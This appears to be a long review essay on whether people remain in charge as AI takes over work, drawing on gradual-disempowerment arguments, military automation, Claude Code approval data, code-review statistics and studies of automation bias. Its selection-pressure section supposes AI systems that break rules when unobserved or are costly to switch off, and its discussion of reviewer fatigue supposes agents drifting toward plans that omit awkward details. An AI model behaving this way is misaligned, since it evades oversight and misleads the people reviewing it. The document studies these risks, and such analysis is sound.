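Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from firms to whole societies. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, with no sudden takeover. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want. Voting and shopping help to keep them that way, but so does the fact that none of them can run without human work. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police.
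2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind, as do states that rely on people for defence or administration.
3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people. Workers can no longer strike effectively, and as wages fall, households have less money with which to influence what firms produce.
4. The economy, the state and culture make one another worse. Companies that profit from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion, for example.
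5. Eventually people can't command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it repairs the economic damage, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, so the state has more power over them. Culture is also a weak safeguard. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers.

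Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI disobeying anyone, because every step could follow an explicit request from a manager or minister with a sensible local reason. A rule that AI must act only on request would therefore not prevent it, unless the rule also limited which work people could hand over.

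The process could start before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win on efficiency, but their work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, important work could drift away from those values even with a person on every team.

The weakest part of the argument is its claim about why institutions serve people now. An earlier online essay, *The benevolence of the butcher*, also held that rich and poor treat each other tolerably because they need each other. Christiano disagreed in the comments, arguing that people whose labour is worthless can still vote, and that states collect taxes by threat of force and so need not rely on the generosity of AI's owners. The owners also depend on institutions, since most of their wealth consists of legal titles that others enforce.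 He doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labour receives 60% of income rather than none.

The essay's author replied that inertia might preserve institutions for a while after people were no longer needed, but that everyone would gradually discover what they could now get away with. A general with a machine army, for instance, would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire. Christiano agreed that this was a real difficulty. Many of the current checks on armies are informal, and he thought societies would have to replace them with formal ones.

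Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence is the *rentier state*, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and so can ignore its citizens. This supports their view, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is one, which suggests that established institutions can survive large oil revenues. However, Norway still needs its people to work, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need anyone to work.

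*The benevolence of the butcher* says the best hope is for people to always direct AI rather than let it act by itself, but that it is hard to imagine how to make this arrangement stable.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. The society they describe slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies have produced mass movements, political conflict and policy reversals. People also act on what they expect, as when savers who fear a bank failure cause one by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives.

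Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that AI could make organising harder. That is a reason to expect opposition to be difficult, but the analysis should still include it. Jedlička shows that the path could branch or reverse, though not that the opposition would win.

### Dependence, selection and an economy of machines

Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop needing people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar erosion of control, but puts more weight on how hard it would be to reverse once people depend on AI. In its scenario, AI starts by writing emails, goes on to supervise departments, and ends up running supply chains that nobody could manage without it. By then people have lost the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would be like switching off the power grid.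 Dependence of this kind could trap even a monopolist that had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work.

Other researchers describe the pressure as natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems arguably meet all three conditions, since developers produce many versions, build new models from the successful ones and copy their rivals. Over many generations, systems that need little supervision or are expensive to switch off could become more common, even if nobody wanted them for those reasons. A system that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught may also earn more than one that never breaks it, because it has more options.

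This argument, unlike the one about dependence, predicts that AI itself will get worse. But people do much of the selecting, and they can favour obedience, as they did when they bred dogs. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of its security test, two newer models behaved harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, so development does not always favour recklessness. Selection is more worrying when buyers can't see the bad trait. A company can easily tell that an AI has raised its profits without knowing that it did so by cheating a supplier.

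A more extreme argument ends with an economy that no longer needs people. Suppose investors set up companies run entirely by AI, first in finance and logistics, then in mining, forestry and manufacturing. If these companies could supply one another with everything they needed, people would have nothing to offer them in trade. No single developer would have built this economy, so nobody would be responsible for making all of it safe. Machines can work under the sea or in space, without the air, water, food and narrow range of temperatures that people need. Ordinary pollution from such an economy could therefore kill people even if no AI intended to harm them.

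This would take far more than firms dropping their reviews. Machines would have to do all the physical work, including building and repairing other machines. At present, owners can also replace a company's management, and governments can shut companies down. The argument works only if owners and governments lose those powers or never use them, so it depends on something like the erosion of control that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

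### When a war may be lost in minutes

Armies face the same pressure, even though they have no customers or prices. If an incoming missile will land in five minutes and a commander needs ten to approve a response, the approval will come too late. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would have little choice but to rely on automated defences, because removing AI from its military would leave it outmatched. In 2014, a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. There were suggestions that it might later also strike back automatically.

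The things that could preserve human review at the payroll companies are weaker among the great powers. No higher government can fine them, and a war may end the contest before anyone can punish a country that cheats. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software change could remove human approval without changing anything they can see.

States do have a much stronger shared interest in avoiding accidents. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Automated systems on both sides might have exchanged fire before anyone could make that judgement. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. The market soon recovered, but a similar accident between automated weapons could kill people.

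If automation on both sides made such a war likely enough, the payoffs would no longer form a prisoner's dilemma. A state might do better to keep its people in charge even after its rival had automated. But leaders may not see it that way. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials racing to have AI improve itself would accept more than a 10% chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

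How much speed matters also depends on the decision. A missile defence has to fire within minutes. Retaliation can wait if a country's weapons will survive the attack, which is one reason to put nuclear missiles on submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might make submarines easy to find, which would create pressure to automate retaliation too.

### Do organisations change too slowly for this?

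These arguments assume that organisations respond readily to incentives, but many don't. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out this view at length. It argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

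If they are right, much human review will survive for years after a simple cost calculation would favor dropping it. Voters and regulators would have time to see how the early cases turn out. But delay alone doesn't change the incentive to drop review. A payroll company that takes five years to do so will still do it, unless someone uses those years to change what the company gains from dropping it.

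Kapoor and colleagues don't think that every human step deserves protection. They say existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they criticise people who treat present arrangements as fixed. They object when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and they ask whether drug testing could be faster. Their position is a reason to think that people still have choices, including some that would remove a person from the loop.

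The argument from slow change also applies better to old firms than to new ones. A hospital or bank may take a decade to reorganise, but a new company has nothing to reorganise and can start with almost no staff. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence*, people can lose their place even if the human-only firms never adapt. New firms still need licences, insurance and customers who trust them, so people are most protected in medicine or aviation and much less so in software. The software company that He and colleagues followed, for example, moved much of its code review to AI in little more than two years.

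### Inevitable, and also good?

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, take nearly the opposite view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will happen whatever anyone chooses, and they also approve of it. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

They base their prediction on history. Inventors often make the same discovery independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both built cities on grids, taxed their subjects and kept standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order.

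They think attempts to prevent a technology fail when it brings a large advantage quickly, as nuclear weapons did. They consider two apparent exceptions. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but it had coal, oil and gas to use instead. Nobody clones humans, but cloning would take decades to give a country much of an advantage. They expect AI that replaces workers to bring a large advantage quickly. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

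In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that the claim is unfalsifiable, because any technology that people decline to use can be dismissed as not useful enough. This is partly fair. The claim would be testable if somebody said in advance which technologies bring a quick and decisive advantage, but Barnett and colleagues mostly identify them afterwards. Drago also notes that the Aztecs used the wheel on toys but not for transport.

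Drago's main example of steering technology is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. It shows that people can change the order in which technologies become practical. But Barnett and colleagues accept that people can choose between sources of energy, because one can replace another. The dispute is therefore about whether people working with AI can remain a close substitute for AI working alone. In advanced chess, people working with computers remained competitive for some years, until human mistakes began to decide the games. Drago thinks that tools that exploit AI's weaknesses could keep people competitive for a long time, but that developers must build them soon, while ordinary people still have the money to buy them.

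The prediction has a larger gap, at least as an argument against human approval. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and say only that forgoing it entirely seems impossible. An approval gate is one such regulation. States built nuclear weapons, consistent with the prediction, and then put elaborate human controls on firing them. A country could likewise develop AI able to do every job and still require a person to approve large payments or dismissals. This would slow the country down, and the disadvantage might become too great, but an argument about which technologies people invent can't establish whether it would.

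Full automation could be unavoidable without being good, and Barnett and colleagues argue separately, and much more briefly, that it would be good. They expect it to bring material abundance, longer lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain, and they think these gains will far outweigh the harms. If they are right, people would die waiting for cures if automation were delayed. But they don't explain how people without wages would get a share of the abundance, or what would make institutions continue to serve them, which is the problem that Kulveit and colleagues raise. They also don't show that the cures require people to give up approving important decisions.

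The founders have a commercial interest in both claims. Fortune reported that Mechanize's website puts the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Drago asks why anyone would need to recruit for something inevitable, but the founders can answer that new employees could make it happen sooner.

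Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. His forecast of where present incentives lead is similar to Mechanize's, but he sees it as a danger that people might still prevent. Which of these views people accept can affect the outcome. In the repeated game between the payroll companies, each keeps review only while it expects the other to. If both managers became convinced that review was bound to end, they would drop it at once, even if they could have kept it going.

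## Are people being taken out of the loop?

These predictions are easiest to check in programming, because the software around a coding agent records every prompt, approval and change. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, mostly about its agent Claude Code. The figures cover only Anthropic's customers, and the company benefits when they use its agent more.

### Approvals in Claude Code

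Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, such as running a command, unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people who had signed up since September 2025 used those settings. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 or more sessions did so over 40% of the time. Many of the experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. They interrupted it about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

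Part of this difference may arise because people who distrust an agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, so the figures don't prove that experience makes any one person more trusting. But gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own engineers also stepped in less over time, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

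Half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of unsupervised work between one user message and the next, lasted no more than about 45 seconds, and that figure barely changed. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were gradually giving the agent freedom it could already have handled.

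Those figures are nearly a year old, and the default has changed since then. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a mode in which software reviews the agent's actions.

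Approving every step was the default until August. Users who want to do that now have to change a setting, and people tend to keep the default.

Still, many users had already stopped checking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. For these users, auto mode adds a check, though a machine performs it. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

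Users who did see the prompts approved 97% of them. Most were probably for routine commands, so a high rate is no surprise, but Anthropic suspects that many people were clicking by reflex. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans for the work.

### Who decides what to build

Counting approvals doesn't show how much authority people have over an agent, because it treats rejecting a plan, which changes what the agent does for the next hour, the same as rejecting a command, which may only lead it to try another way of doing the same thing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers a better measure, based on about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each one as made by the person or by Claude.

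On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user kept control of execution, and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning.

A long run of unsupervised actions can also mean that the person gave good instructions. Users whom the model rated as novices at the task triggered about five actions per prompt, while those it rated as experts triggered twelve. An accountant who states exactly which rules a program must enforce has less reason to interrupt than someone who asks for "something to check the accounts", and has more control over the result.

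These averages count every decision equally, whatever its consequences. Choosing which command to run is an execution decision, but if the command deletes a customer database, that choice matters more than most planning decisions. The study also excludes sessions that ran with no user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Human authority is probably weakest in those sessions.

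### Delegation and collaboration

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers many other kinds of work. In these reports, a conversation counts as "automation" if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as "augmentation" if the user works through it with Claude, for example by refining a draft or asking for an explanation.

On Claude.ai, the ordinary chat service, the split between automation and augmentation has hardly changed. Anthropic put automation at about 50% of use in September 2025. Augmentation made up 52% of conversations that November and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude.ai for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, the reverse of the pattern in Claude Code. These users may bring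 harder work that needs more discussion, or they may now use an agent for the tasks they want to delegate.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate far more. In September 2025, 77% of their use was automation. The share fell sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how the workflows are classified, not to people taking back control. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests, and Anthropic's system labels each as a separate task. Over the same three months, the shares of sales outreach and financial market monitoring, both largely automatic, at least doubled.

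The steady figure for chat may also not reflect a shift from one product to another. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared similar pieces of work done in different products. When people wrote a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat or in Anthropic's office agent Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Across all kinds of output, a classifier rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same task. If work moves from chat to agents, people will delegate more overall even if nobody changes how they use either one.

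### Review of the finished code

A programmer who no longer approves each command may still inspect the finished code before it takes effect. Adobe and the robotics company Nuro both use auto mode this way. Their agents work alone, overnight in Nuro's case, and engineers receive the finished changes for review. This replaces hundreds of small approvals with one large review, which keeps a human in the loop only if someone reads the code.

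By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of proposed changes at the software company that had told its engineers to double their output. People reviewed a smaller share of changes than before, and a larger share of their reviews were approvals without comment. According to a study by He and colleagues, reviews with a comment fell from about 39% of changes to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

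The number of changes tripled over this period, so the percentages don't show how much reviewing people did. Combining them with the growth in volume gives a rough picture, scaled to 100 changes at the start:

| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

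People at this company reviewed more than twice as many changes as before and commented on more of them. Yet about nine times as many changes went through without a person reviewing them. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each review had more to cover.

When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review and spent about 20% longer in review. The company they studied ran short of reviewers, and late in the study it began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. It was unusually keen to adopt AI and set no limit on spending for AI tools, so other companies have probably moved less in this direction.

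*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the contributors it calls "fleet operators", whose work showed the most automation, the rate dropped below 30%. People reviewed only about 50% of these contributors' changes even before coding agents arrived, so the agents explain only part of the difference.

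### Inside the laboratories

By the end of the period, 17% of changes to that public code showed traces of AI. This is a minimum, since much AI-written code is unlabeled, and it is weak evidence about the private code that AI companies use to build their leading models.

By August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents were logging six hours of interactive work for every hour its employees worked, according to the company's own report, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Instead of reading it all, employees build tools that summarise what the agents are doing, and watch those.

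Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Removing the person saves the most time when waiting for them causes most of the delay. Anthropic makes auto mode the default for its own staff too, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

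### What companies say they allow

Surveys cover more than programming tools, but their results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. In August 2026, VentureBeat asked businesses whether they let AI agents change live systems without human review if the changes pass automated tests. Of those that use autonomous agents, 56% allowed this for certain changes or were working to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July.

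The 56% includes 32% of enterprises that already allowed AI agents to make production changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were working towards it (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

Plumb sees a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations. The share fell from 88% to 61% even among people who made the final decision on buying AI. These people made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group, which might explain part of the overall fall.

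That check is useful but isn't conclusive. Only 140 people answered in August, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points. This sample wasn't random, because VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose to take part. Different people also answered each month. In the same two surveys, the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Businesses rarely adopt software that fast, so the two groups probably differed in ways that the comparison of decision-makers missed. The share who expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability barely changed, from 31% to 30%.

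The respondents had reason to be cautious. Of those whose organisations test AI before releasing it, 61% said at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year.

Larger companies report using agents more and also setting some limits on them. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* for the third quarter of 2026, the share of organisations building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62% in one quarter, and 49% had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide by itself. The previous round surveyed 204 leaders of American organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, so it did not include small firms.

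The 49% can include both broad and narrow bans. A bank that forbids AI to approve mortgages would count towards it, and so would one that forbids AI only to move more than $10 million. Small changes in the wording of survey questions may also affect the results. In the third-quarter survey, the use of several agents together was 25%, up from 6% in each of the two previous quarters, but KPMG had earlier reported that the share of organisations coordinating multiple agents rose from 9% to 18% in the second quarter.

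### Fewer approvals or less authority?

Some firms have removed people and then brought them back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025, its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, though it kept the assistant.

The trend therefore does not run in one direction everywhere. The shift away from human involvement is clearest for approvals of single actions, which experienced users were already giving up before Anthropic changed the default. People need not lose much authority as a result. A person who rejects a bad plan and reads the finished work before it takes effect may control the outcome better than one who clicks "approve" two hundred times.

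But that depends on the later review, which was also becoming less thorough at the company He and colleagues studied. Agents produced more code than the reviewers could read, and the company let the rest through, without anyone having to decide that human judgement no longer mattered. This is the strongest evidence of a real loss of authority, though it comes from one enthusiastic company in a field where many mistakes are easy to reverse.

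People can also lose their part in the work without being laid off. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports that interviewees at 58 companies using Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical jobs make up a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring than before, and that its managers now look more for judgement and autonomy than for technical skill. Fewer newcomers get the chance to learn how to review the AI's work, even though the people who already review it keep their jobs.

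## Does a person in the loop improve the result?

The harm from this decline in review depends on what the reviewers were catching. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists doubted that people could supervise machines well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by to take over if something went wrong.

She observed that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, and then leave people with whatever the designers couldn't automate. Usually this means watching for faults and taking over in an emergency, and automation makes both harder. A practised operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after years of only watching may overshoot and make the output swing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour before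 their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and an emergency demands more skill than a normal day.

Monitoring is also hard, because even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions as it makes them "an impossible task", because the computer was installed to decide faster and weigh more factors than operators can. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

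### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and describe several ways in which reviewers fail. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect even a skilled and rested reviewer. Approval fatigue builds up over many requests, until the reviewer stops reading them. Loss of skill takes months or years, and rest won't fix it, because the reviewer may read everything carefully and still miss the mistake.

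*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggested grades that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but still graded only 46% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

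Some of this may be deference to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had.

Showing the evidence for an AI's suggestion can make a wrong suggestion more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave dermatology questions to 46 physicians. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought no source supported the AI kept their correct answer in 23 of 25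 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought a source did. The difference is large, though it rests on only 48 cases. Explanations may not help much either. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove the harm that biased AI advice did to clinicians' accuracy.

Other studies found that AI advice made experts' judgements worse much less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing AI advice in 0.6% of observations.

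These rates look low partly because they include the many cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Dratsch and colleagues counted only the cases in which the AI's advice was wrong. A hospital needs the first kind of rate to know how often its patients will be harmed, but anyone judging whether doctors are a safeguard against the AI's errors needs the second.

Doctors in a real clinic may also be more careful than volunteers in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. If the doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, the classifier should have found some difference.

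Approval fatigue is harder to measure, since a high approval rate may only mean that most requests are harmless. Hospital software offers better evidence. Ancker and colleagues, whose work Mitchell and colleagues cite, studied the computer reminders that 112 primary care clinicians received. Their chance of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. The clinicians dismissed messages and a tired supervisor of an agent approves them, but both do whatever lets them get on with their work.

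In the best-known study of lost skill, Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had begun to use AI for some procedures. Before the centres adopted AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall.

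AI may affect beginners differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees who had learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. This is weak evidence because only six doctors took part. But software that marks growths on a screen could plausibly teach beginners where to look, while letting experts rely on the marks instead of searching for themselves.

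Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make the AI worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in further training. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour short, confident plans that leave out awkward details. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a deployed agent, but it would follow from how developers commonly train and evaluate these systems.

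### Are people and AI better together?

A reviewer with all these faults might still be better than none. To find out, researchers have to measure how people do alone, how the AI does alone, and how they do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that did this. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. If only accuracy mattered, it would have been better on average to let whichever did better work alone.

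The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds from photographs, using the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for both tasks. They were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews, and their involvement lowered its accuracy. They were better than the AI at identifying birds, and the combination beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

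Most of that AI predated today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The agents may have made mistakes, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the results show the same pattern as the earlier ones, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

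*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Access to GPT-4 barely improved their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues suspected that the physicians didn't know how to use GPT-4. They instructed the model to make its own diagnosis, compare that with the physician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. In a trial with 70 physicians and the same kind of cases, this closed most of the gap between physicians using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone.

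The table gives the percentage scores from these studies, and from the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Diagnosis with ordinary GPT-4 | 74 | 92 | 76 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 set up to compare opinions | 75 | 87 | 82 to 85 |
| Dermatology questions | 71 | 87.5 | 83 |

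Only the bird-watchers who used AI did better than both people alone and AI alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it was small enough to be due to chance.

The dermatology figures show how a reviewer can make a good AI's results worse. The physicians made 736 decisions, and the published counts imply that the AI's own answer was right in 644 of them and wrong in 92. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases the AI got wrong. But they reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 it got right, mostly because they kept a mistaken answer of their own. In total, the physicians got 608 right with the AI's help, 36 fewer than the AI alone.

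In general, a reviewer improves on the AI's accuracy only if

error rate × share of errors fixed > (1 − error rate) × share of right answers spoiled.

These physicians fixed about 34% of the AI's errors and changed about 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, they would have improved the results only if the AI was wrong more than about 24% of the time. This AI, which ran on Llama 4, a fairly weak model by current standards, was wrong 12.5% of the time. As with the clerk who checked invoices, the reviewer's own mistakes matter more as the AI improves.

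People can also improve on the results of an AI that is already good. According to *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and improved even on questions that it could not solve by itself, which they can't have done by copying its answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of several people and several AI models did best because people and AI tended to make different errors, which cancelled out. But those groups combined many separate opinions, which is different from asking one person to approve one AI's answer.

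Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, software sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read those at highest risk. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this found 29% more cancers and cut the reading work by 44%, without a significant rise in false alarms. Results therefore improved with one fewer radiologist on most cases. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so we can't tell from it whether the remaining radiologist was needed.

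Most of these trials used written cases, but NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports one with real patients. The tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

### Driverless cars

The case for removing the person is stronger in driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo's figures to June 2025, covering 96 million miles, show a 91% reduction in crashes that caused a serious injury or worse.

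The comparison group was human drivers in general, based on police crash records. Waymo's researchers adjusted those records for unreported crashes and for the streets where its taxis run. The group includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, alert driver would be harder to beat. Waymo has an interest in the result, but insurance claims support it. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles and would have expected about 26 from human drivers.

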